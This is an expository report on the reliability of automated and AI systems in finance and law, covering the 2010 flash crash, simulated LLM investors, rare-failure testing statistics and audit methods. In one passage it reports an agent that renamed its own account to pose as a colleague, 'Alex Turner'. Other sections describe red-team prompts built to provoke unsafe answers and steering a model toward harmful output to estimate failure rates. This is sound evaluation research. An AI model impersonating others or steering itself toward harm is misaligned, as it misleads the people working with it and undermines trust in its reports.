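The media identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company replied that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed such trades easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Eric Hunsader, the head of the market-data firm Nanex, said Waddell & Reed's algorithm was a distraction from the real cause. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the company's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up every buy order at the ten best prices.

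Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, examined records of individual trades. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When the buy orders at the best price are nearly used up, high-frequency traders tend to sell into the last of them, leaving slower traders to sell at a lower price. On a calm day this speeds up small price changes without pushing the market in one direction, but on 6 May prices were already falling and it drove them down faster. Market makers, who normally stand ready to buy and sell, may also hold back if they keep losing money this way.

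In 2015 US prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, a British trader working from home, had also contributed to the 2010 flash crash. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. He pleaded guilty the following year. He had done the same on many other days without a crash, so his orders were at most one contributing cause.

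The sell algorithm probably did not cause the crash by itself either. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so afterward, while the price was recovering. Its speed may still have contributed, because the same sale might have gone unnoticed if it had taken five hours. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", which fits the evidence better than any of the single-cause explanations.

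Waddell & Reed was arguably careless to sell $4.1 billion of contracts without a price limit, but it could not have discovered the danger by checking whether its algorithm followed instructions, because it did. To foresee the crash, the company would have needed to know how other firms' programs would respond to a sudden sale on a bad day for the market. By 2:45 p.m. many firms were selling, so Waddell & Reed could not have ended the crash by stopping its own algorithm, whereas Knight could have ended its own losses by disconnecting a router.

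### Simulated investors in a fund

Researchers can study crashes by putting programs into an artificial market and varying one condition at a time, which they can't do with a real crash. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could redeem their shares early or stay.

Redeeming pays exactly 1. Staying pays more if the economy is strong, but less if many others leave, because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them. In the main version of the experiment, the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out 1. With N investors, W of whom redeem, an investor who stays receives

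(N − 1.25W) ÷ (N − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else leaves, but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are then stable, and each investor has to guess what the others will do. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.05 even if all the others leave, so nobody has a reason to redeem.

One study tested two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best. The second was an LLM, DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. Both behaved sensibly when the answer was clear. In the uncertain middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56, while the LLM investors split. The LLM investors had identical instructions but formed different expectations of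 one another, so it was hard to predict how many would redeem.

The experimenters then added default risk. Staying now paid an amount based on the full return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average unchanged. The LLM investors calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning investors redeemed at nearly every value of θ, even where staying was clearly better.

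The cause lies in how the programs learn. After each round, a Q-learning investor updates its estimate of an action's value:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so that staying is worth 1.6 on average. Each default multiplies the investor's estimate of that value by 0.9, and five in a row bring it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate falls below 1, the investor redeems and no longer sees the good results that would correct it, except when it tries an action at random, which it does less and less often. Redeeming also reduces the payoff for the investors who stay. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

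When each LLM investor received a slightly inaccurate private signal of θ, they all redeemed if their own signal fell below a certain level, and total redemptions became predictable. Inaccurate signals made the Q-learning investors redeem too often, though some still stayed invested.

### Conflicting results from other simulations

A later experiment was less encouraging than these results, which could suggest that LLMs are the safer investors. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), 15 LLM depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank could survive if they stayed, but it failed in 77% of trials. With four of the seven models tested, it failed every time. When the depositors could form a coalition and promise to keep their money in the bank, the failure rate fell to 26%. Coalitions worked best if many depositors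 joined early, before withdrawals began to prompt more withdrawals.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the outcome depended on the depositors' choices, which resembles the middle range where Anand and colleagues' LLM investors also disagreed. The depositors in Fu and colleagues' study decided repeatedly and saw the bank weaken. Each round, they reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw their action at random. A depositor who reported only 5% every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at least once in 12 rounds, so small probabilities of withdrawing could add up to a bank run. The 77% is therefore weak evidence of how often real banks would fail if their customers used LLMs.

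In another experiment, described in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI traders had inherited some human biases and may herd, or copy one another, when that is the best choice. Such herding improves market discipline but could still threaten stability. Ross and colleagues found a related danger in their simulated market, where LLM traders moved prices together when they all received the same false commentary.

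Simulations like these can show that a mechanism is possible and which condition triggers it. Anand and colleagues' evidence for the hot stove effect is particularly convincing because the excessive redemptions appeared when they added default risk and changed nothing else about the payoffs. A simulation can't show how likely the same behavior is in a real market, where firms use many different programs, test them before risking money and limit what they can trade. Its results can also go out of date quickly. The fund experiment used a single LLM from 2025, and Fu and colleagues found large differences between models.

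### How far AI agents trade on their own

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. Algorithmic trading includes programs that only decide when to buy the shares a pension fund has asked for, so the estimate doesn't mean that AI agents choose most investments. Trading firms guard their strategies closely, so outsiders can't easily tell how much freedom their programs have.

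LLMs mostly give financial advice. Fu and colleagues mention Ant Group's Ma Xiaocai, which recommends investments to tens of millions of users of the Chinese payment app Alipay, and Intuit's Credit Karma app in ChatGPT, which suggests credit products. In both cases the customer still has to act on the advice. *Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults said they had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Of these users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations. In May 2026, Anand and colleagues still expected the expansion of agents that carry out financial tasks with little human oversight to come soon.

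Requiring a customer's approval may not make much difference in a panic. If a million people ask the same model whether to sell as prices fall, and most follow its answer, their orders reach the market together, much as if the model had placed them itself. A broker could see the orders but might not know that they came from the same advice. Anand and colleagues therefore suggest that financial firms may need to find out whether and how their customers use AI.

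## What testing can show before a system is used

Simulated markets can show that a failure is possible, but a lender or court choosing a system also needs to know how often it will fail. The usual method is to run the system on cases with known answers and count the errors. This works well for a system that gets 5 cases in 100 wrong. A near-perfect system will often make no errors in the whole test, and that result doesn't show whether its true error rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million.

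### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets n test cases right in a row. If the cases are independent, a system with error rate p does this with probability

(1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 1 in 100 and 50 test cases, the probability is 61%, so 50 clean results are weak evidence that a system is better than that. Testers usually rule out any error rate that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

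p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Error rate to demonstrate | Tests, if none fails | Tests, if one fails | Expert time for the clean run, at 10 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5,000 hours, or about 3 working years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 500,000 hours, or about 300 working years |

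The last column matters most for courts, because a lawyer has to read each draft ruling, whereas a second program can check 3 million interest calculations in an afternoon.

A good system can also fail such a test. If the target is 1 error in 1,000 cases, a system that errs in 1 case in 2,000 has half the target error rate, but only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases.

The rule gives only an upper limit on the error rate, which makes it hard to compare two good systems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model before and after extra training in writing secure code. Each version typically makes no mistakes in 2,000 attempts. Both error rates are then probably below 0.15%, but the test doesn't show whether the training helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand attempts.

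### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that no realistic test of software could demonstrate such a rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

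Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways to shorten the testing. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, which still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams each write a version of the program and let the aircraft follow the majority. This gives a tiny failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at such low rates would take another impossibly long test. Kim and colleagues found that different LLMs often choose the same wrong answer, which is a reason to doubt independence in LLMs too.

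Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If testers know nothing else about a system, then after t hours without a failure it has about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. The chance of running for s more hours without a failure is t ÷ (t + s). By the same formula, a lender whose system makes no errors in 3,000 tests has about a 3% chance of an error-free first year if it handles 100,000 applications that year. A careful development process or a good record with similar systems can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims thousands of times stronger than the test results.

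For scattered errors, few lenders need a standard as strict as aviation's, and a large bank can afford 30,000 test cases. Shared faults are harder to test for, because the evidence depends on how many chances the fault has had to appear. A firm that updates its software every week would need 3,000 clean updates in a row, or about 58 years, to show that fewer than 1 update in 1,000 corrupts all its decisions.

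### Cases the test leaves out

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a lending model errs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary applications but in 1 in 20 from people who have recently lost a job. In a good year, 1 applicant in 1,000 has lost a job, and the overall error rate is 1.5 in 10,000. If a recession raises that share to 1 in 10, the error rate rises to 51 in 10,000, which is 34 times as high, even though the model has not changed. Only checks on live decisions would reveal the increase.

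The test cases can also differ from real ones from the start. Lenders often test on old loans, which leaves out everyone they refused. Results from even a perfectly chosen sample apply only to the software tested. Any number of tests on Equifax's server on 16 March 2022 would have missed the fault that new code introduced the next day.

A sample may also miss the worst cases because they are rare. Suppose 1 application in 1,000 leads to an error that costs $5,000, and 1 in 50,000 leads to one that costs $10 million. The common error costs an average of $5 per application, and the rare one costs $200. A test of 3,000 applications has a 94% chance of not including the rare error, which accounts for 98% of the expected loss.

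Testers can search for severe cases, for example by trying an order with a missing price, as happened at Citigroup. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the share of failures among hand-picked cases depends on how the testers picked them.

Testers can search for some rare failures systematically. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small open model 5,694 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, first five times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one rose from 771 to 1,554. Five tries were therefore enough to measure the average accurately, but they missed about half of the prompts that could fail. The researchers also trained a program to predict which apparently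 safe prompts would fail later, based on their wording and similarity to known failures. The 10% of prompts that it ranked as riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures. Testers who can run only a limited number of extra tests should therefore use them on cases that resemble known failures.

### When the reference answer is wrong

To count errors, testers need correct answers to compare with. If a panel of lawyers writes reference answers for 30,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong, a flawless system will disagree with the panel about 300 times. A system that is wrong in 0.01% of cases will make about 3 errors and disagree about 303 times. Chance typically moves the count by about 17 in either direction, so the test can't reliably tell the two systems apart. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows the panel's error rate to within 0.01%.

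The lawyers can re-examine the 303 disagreements, which takes little work and may identify the system's 3 mistakes. This review won't uncover cases in which the panel and the system made the same mistake. Such cases are likely if the system learned from similar experts, as AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator learned from past awards.

A 1% error rate for expert graders is optimistic for many legal questions, because the federal judges in Posner and Saran's comparison often departed from the governing test. Having an LLM grade the answers instead doesn't solve this problem. Broadwater and Broadwater's automatic grader agreed with one author's labels on 80% of 200 answers.

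Testers can learn more by measuring narrower errors that anyone can check, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, a named person who is not a party to the lawsuit, or a miscalculated benefit. A court could establish that a drafting tool invents fewer than 1 citation in 10,000, even though it could never establish that 9,999 rulings in 10,000 are right.

### Right once and right every time

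An LLM may answer the same question differently on another try, so a score from one try per question doesn't show how many questions the model gets right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured the difference between the two in November 2026. They gave 18 models 544 elementary questions in text and pictures, in groups of four related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

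The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions of the questions, they averaged 86%. Much of this drop is expected when several answers must all be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower score is still more useful to a lender, since the model may have to read a dozen figures in a single loan file.

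On Humanity's First Exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and giving them more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A lender that uses an LLM to read photographed payslips is therefore relying on one of its weaker skills. But the exam isn't a sample of ordinary work, because its designers looked for easy questions that would make a model's failure surprising. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on the questions over the previous six months, so the scores may soon be out of date. Even a perfect score on 544 independent questions would only put the error rate below about 1 in 180.

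Rewording alone has a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' answers to several phrasings of each question. A model's score was lowest when it had to answer every phrasing correctly, higher on the original wording alone, and highest when one correct answer was enough. Two applicants with the same history can describe a missed payment in different words, so a lender should care about the lowest score.

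### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

When a system rarely fails, almost all the cases in a direct test go right. Statisticians can avoid much of this testing by deliberately making failures more common in the test and then correcting the results for this change. Several research groups have recently adapted this method to LLMs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, take one question at a time and estimate how often a model would answer it harmfully:

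1. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe example texts. The average difference between the two gives a direction that, when they add it to the activity while the model is writing, makes harmful answers more likely.
2. They bring this unsafe version closer to the original, for example by blending the two versions' word probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few words.
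3. They draw answers from the unsafe version, and another model labels each one as harmful or harmless.
4. They give each harmful answer a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The sum of the weights divided by the number of answers is the estimate.

For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 0.0001, or 1 harmful answer in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who took 500 answers from the original model would see no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

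The estimates generally matched direct counts from 10,000 answers per question but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, however, 10,000 answers include only about one that is harmful, so the comparison is rough for rare harmful answers, where the method is most useful. The method also requires access to the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their best models. An estimate for one question is also of little use for predicting the next. When the researchers reworded a request for ways to make someone feel inferior, one model's chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

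Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address that variation between questions. They measure each test question's chance of producing a bad answer and extrapolate from the ten worst. If the chance is written as 10^(−x), a smaller x means a greater risk. Suppose x is 4 for the worst 1 in 100 questions and 3 for the worst 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that x shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here that factor is three-quarters, so x would be 2.25 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. The estimated chance of a bad answer to that last question is about 2%, although nobody has tested it.

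In one study, researchers used 100 to 1,000 test questions about dangerous substances to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 72% of trials, and it was too low in 34%. The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, so it cannot predict the effect of a recession on loan applications.

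Subset simulation estimates how often a rare event happens by working through a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which wastes computing power. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest answers. They then made small changes to these prompts to build a new set of 1,000, all with answers at least as long as the shortest one from the prompts they had kept. They repeated this until enough answers reached 20,000 tokens.

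For the model Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of answers started at 440 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set started at 645. In the third set, 33% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 3.3 in 1,000, based on 2,800 prompts. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it also worked on models the researchers could reach only over the internet. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and building them differently sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. The researchers say their probabilities do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use.

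In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues published a method for estimating how often models with extra safety training fail. They compare a model's word probabilities before and after that training, then reverse the change, continuing past the original model until failures become common. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 attempts (12%) failed at a setting 5.5 steps away from the trained model. The word probabilities of those failures show how steeply the failure rate falls with each step back toward the trained model. If it fell fourfold per step, the trained model's failure rate would be about 2,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 17,000.

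Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, and one of the other four was eight times too low. For the same programming tasks, reweighting gave some much larger errors, including an estimate more than 60 times too low, because the altered model rarely failed in the way the trained model did. Angell and colleagues' way of creating an unsafe version might have done better, but a tester can't know in advance which kinds of failure a sample has missed.

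| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights and a reliable judge | The unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original | Harmful requests, flattery and invented facts |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Each question's chance of a bad answer | Real questions resemble the test, and the worst ones keep to the same curve | Dangerous substances and power-seeking actions |
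| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Only prompts and answers | Failures come in degrees, and the artificial prompts are relevant | Overlong and repetitive answers |
| Reversing safety training (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Word probabilities from before and after training | The failure rate falls steadily along the way back | One model's short pieces of code |

None of these groups tested its method on legal or financial decisions. Angell and colleagues mention law and finance only in their plans for future work. Reweighting and training reversal would not be simple to transfer, because they estimate how often a model fails by chance on a given prompt. If an LLM misreads a particular payslip layout every time, the number of errors depends on how many applicants have such payslips, and older scoring software has no randomness. Subset simulation is a better fit for trading, where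 losses vary in size and a firm can run its program through thousands of simulated market days, although the result would depend on how realistic those days are.

A firm also has to decide whether it would rather overestimate or underestimate the risk of a severe error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using very small models. The best method depended on how heavily each kind of mistake counted. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, a method that tended to guess too high could be best. Overestimating would be the sensible choice for software whose errors can make people lose their homes.

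### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, not just a sample of them. It is written so that another program, the proof checker, can verify each step. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

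LLMs are making proofs much easier to write. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct reports that using Claude to verify the mathematics behind its VEIL project took only one to two times as long as writing the project's paper. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that an LLM can do this work even though it makes mistakes, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

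A proof about a program may cover only a narrow property. For example, it may show that the program can't crash with a memory error as long as its input is no larger than a set size. That proof doesn't cover larger inputs or wrong results that cause no crash.

For a simple financial rule, proving one narrow property can be enough. If the borrowers were right about Wells Fargo's software, an attempt to prove that it never counted legal fees above the cap would have failed at once. A random check of accounts could easily have missed the few wrong refusals. Similarly, Knight Capital could have tried to prove that its router never buys more than the customer ordered, but a proof about the new code would not have covered the eighth server, which was running the old code.

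Several things outside the proof also have to be right. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, lists some of them for a proof about another company's software, including the statement of the property, the assumptions behind it, and the translation of the program into the language of the proof. In Succinct's project, a mistake in these trusted parts made a theorem weaker than the company's paper had claimed. Claude had proved the stronger version anyway, and the project also found a real bug.

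The right property to prove is easiest to state when experts have already written an exact specification. Apple, for example, proved that its new encryption code matches two published US standards. Laws are rarely that exact. A proof that Australia's Robodebt program correctly divided annual income by 26 would not have made the debts lawful. A proof about a scoring formula also doesn't show whether a credit file contains someone else's debt. Nobody has a mathematical definition of reading a payslip correctly, so a lender that uses an LLM for this can prove things only about the conventional software around it, such as a rule that blocks any loan above a certain amount.

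Even a valid proof that the right software enforces a limit may not protect a firm if the limit is badly chosen. Citigroup could have proved that its system blocked every order above its limit for a single share, but this would not have prevented the mistaken sale in 2022, because most of the orders were below that limit.

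## Finding errors while a system is running

Passed tests and valid proofs apply to the software as it was before launch. After launch, its owner has to find errors among live decisions, which have no reference answers. Firms and courts can do this in several ways, and each misses errors that another would catch.

### Comparing separate records

Reconciliation means comparing a system's records with a separate record of the same events. A broker can check its customers' orders against the trades an exchange reports, a comparison that Knight Capital's router did not make. A lender can check its loan accounts against its bank statement. Software can do this for every transaction and report a mismatch within seconds in trading or by the next morning in banking.

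Loan payment records must be compared with the bank statement line by line. If a program credits one borrower's $500 payment to another borrower's loan, the day's total still agrees with the bank statement, but the first borrower appears to have missed a payment.

Reconciliation fails if both records come from the same source. When Equifax asked a debt collector to confirm a disputed debt, the collector could repeat its original mistake. Many decisions also have no second record to check against. For example, no record outside the lender shows whether it should have refused a loan. Even when two records exist, a mismatch does not show which one is wrong. The Post Office trusted Horizon's figure over the cash in the till, and Robodebt could turn a difference between two income figures into a debt.

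AI agents keep long logs of their work, and another program can check an agent's conclusions against its log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another log, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

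An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, so the percentages are approximate. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms such a check would raise in successful ones.

### Random audits

In a random audit, people fully re-examine a randomly chosen sample of decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 100 wrong. If auditors re-examine 1% of the decisions, or 10,000, the work takes about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. On average, the sample will include one error. But each error has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the audit misses all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

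Auditors can also look at a wrong decision and approve it. If they recognise only 60% of the errors they see, each error has a 0.6% chance of being found, and the chance of finding none is 0.994^100, or 55%. By the rule of three, an audit that finds no errors is compatible with up to 300 errors a year if the auditors miss nothing, and up to 500 if they recognise 60%. If perfect auditors find one error, the best estimate is 100 a year, but the true number could plausibly be from about 3 to 560.

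*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) gives a formula for the sample needed to find at least one of C errors among N items with probability P:

sample size = N × [1 − (1 − P)^(1/C)]

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 errors, the auditors would have to examine about 29,500 decisions, which would take three people a year. Auditors need far fewer samples when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking that staff understand AI-assisted research, calculates that 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure if 1 in 4 cases fails, but that about 46,000 are needed if 1 in 10,000 fails.

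Random audits are better at finding faults that affect many decisions. If a fault causes 500 wrong decisions, the chance that a 1% sample misses all of them is 0.7%, or 5% if the auditors recognise only 60% of the errors they review. On average, the fault causes 100 wrong decisions before one enters the sample. A busy lender might make that many in an hour, but at Wells Fargo, where the faulty software made about one wrong refusal a day, it would have taken more than three months.

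### Estimating what the auditors missed

The 60% recognition rate is invented, and a real audit team needs to measure its own. It can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. It can also have two reviewers examine the same decisions separately and compare what they find. If the first finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

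n1 × n2 ÷ m

For example, the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are also two-thirds of the total, there are 15 errors. Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so they probably missed one.

Webster and Kemp trace the mark-recapture method to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark (*Estimating Omissions from Searches*, 2012). They note that it works for any search by two or more people. Software engineers have used it to estimate the number of faults in large programs, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). Webster and Kemp also found that the commonly used formulas often give totals that are too small.

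A bigger problem for audits is that the formula assumes every error is equally easy to find. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017) states the same condition for using the formula in astronomy. Suppose there are 40 errors. Twenty are obvious, such as a wrong date, and each reviewer finds 90% of them. The other 20 are subtle, such as a misread payslip that gives a believable income, and each reviewer finds 10% of them. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors and both find about 16.4 of the same ones, so the formula gives about 24 instead of 40. If neither reviewer noticed any subtle errors, the formula would give 20, however many there were.

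The shared errors produce a large m, which makes the reviewers look thorough and the estimate too low. But if one reviewer specialises in income and the other in property values, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. Using two LLMs as the reviewers is likely to make the estimate too low, because LLMs tend to share errors.

### Auditing the costliest cases

An audit team can examine more of the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. In the earlier example, suppose that 20,000 of the 1,000,000 decisions are foreclosures, and that these contain 10 of the 100 errors. Each foreclosure error costs $100,000, and the other 90 errors cost $500 each. The team still has time for 10,000 audits, but it uses 8,000 of them on foreclosures.

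| | Random sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosures examined | 200 | 8,000 |
| Other decisions examined | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| Chance of finding a wrong foreclosure | 10% | 99% |
| The same, if auditors recognise 60% of errors | 6% | 94% |
| Average harm done by the errors in the sample | About $10,000 | About $400,000 |

To estimate the total number of errors from the weighted sample, the team counts each error in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A wrong foreclosure counts as 2.5 errors because the team examined 2 in every 5 foreclosures. Any other error counts as 490, since the team examined only 1 in 490 of the remaining decisions.

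The method depends on recognising severe cases in advance. If the 10 severe errors were hidden among the ordinary decisions, the weighted sample would have a 2% chance of finding one, compared with 10% for the random sample.

Financial auditors often choose accounts with a probability proportional to their reported dollar value, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds an AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong to this approach. Auditors sample until they know the misstated share of the money to a chosen precision. If the AI's predictions are unrelated to the errors, the method adjusts to stop relying on them.

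Auditors who favor records with large reported values will probably miss a $5 million sale recorded as $5. This matters less to Shekhar and colleagues, who mainly want to find overstated amounts, than to a lender that may have recorded a customer's payment as smaller than it was.

Auditors who check only suspicious cases can also draw wrong conclusions. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers usually investigate the claims their model ranks as most suspicious, so they may never discover kinds of fraud that the model ranks low. It recommends choosing claims at random, with suspicious-looking claims more likely to be chosen.

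Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, combine the two approaches. Auditors check every decision in which the system's confidence is below a threshold, and spot-check a random share of the rest. An error among the spot checks raises the threshold, so that auditors see more cases, and an error below the threshold lowers it slightly. This keeps the share of errors that escape the auditors close to a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor. The share can differ from the target by at most

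(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ n

where η sets how far the threshold moves after an error, γ is the chance of a spot check, and n is the number of errors.

With 100 errors and a 1% spot check, 1/γ alone is 100, so the formula allows a gap of 100 percentage points and the guarantee is worthless. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and they offer another version that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. In this example, that version's margin is at least 1 in 10,000, which is the system's error rate before any audit. In their two safety tests, the AI was wrong in 21% and 30% of cases. They also assume that the auditor is always right.

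### Running a second system in parallel

A second system can decide the same cases without its decisions taking effect, and people can then review the cases where the two disagree. The second system can be less accurate than the first. If the main system makes 100 errors in 1,000,000 decisions and the second makes 1,000, they will disagree about 1,100 times, assuming they never get the same case wrong. Reviewing those cases takes about 180 hours and could reveal all 100 errors, whereas the random audit took 1,700 hours and found one error on average.

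Comparing two systems' decisions helps less if both make the same mistakes, for example because they read the same faulty credit file. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors, the comparison can reveal only the other half, and the lender can't tell from the disagreements that it missed the rest.

Running the old version beside the new one for a few days is a good way to check an update, and would have exposed Equifax's scoring fault almost at once. It does not help with a fault that both versions contain. It also works poorly for questions without an agreed answer. In Rizner's contract experiment, two models gave opposite advice, so a reviewer would have had to read nearly every case.

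### Watching for changes

Monitoring can compare a system's current inputs and results with its past ones. Lenders often use the population stability index to measure how much the mix of applicants has changed. They divide applicants into groups and add up, over the groups,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a total above 0.25 indicates a large change. In the recession example from the testing section, the share of applicants who had recently lost a job rose from 0.1% to 10%. That makes the index about 0.47, so the lender would get a warning as soon as the new applications arrived, long before anyone defaulted. It would get no warning if its application form didn't ask about recent job losses.

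Monitoring overall results can miss rare errors. If a lender handles 2,000 applications a day and normally approves 60%, it expects 1,200 approvals, with a standard deviation of 22. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only if daily approvals changed by about 66, so it would probably miss a fault that wrongly refused 20 people a day. Averaging over 30 days lowers the threshold to about 12 a day, but takes a month. Even then, Wells Fargo's one wrong refusal a day would have been too few to detect.

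Monitoring for changes misses faults that have been present since launch, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Many alarms also have harmless causes, such as an advertising campaign that attracts younger applicants.

Watching outcomes, such as whether borrowers repay, is more direct but slower. If a lender counts a loan as bad after three missed payments in a row, it can't learn about a bad approval for at least three months. The lender also has no outcome to watch for applicants it refused.

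### When only some outcomes are visible

Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it from experience with a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no repayment record for loans that the officer had refused and the AI would have approved.

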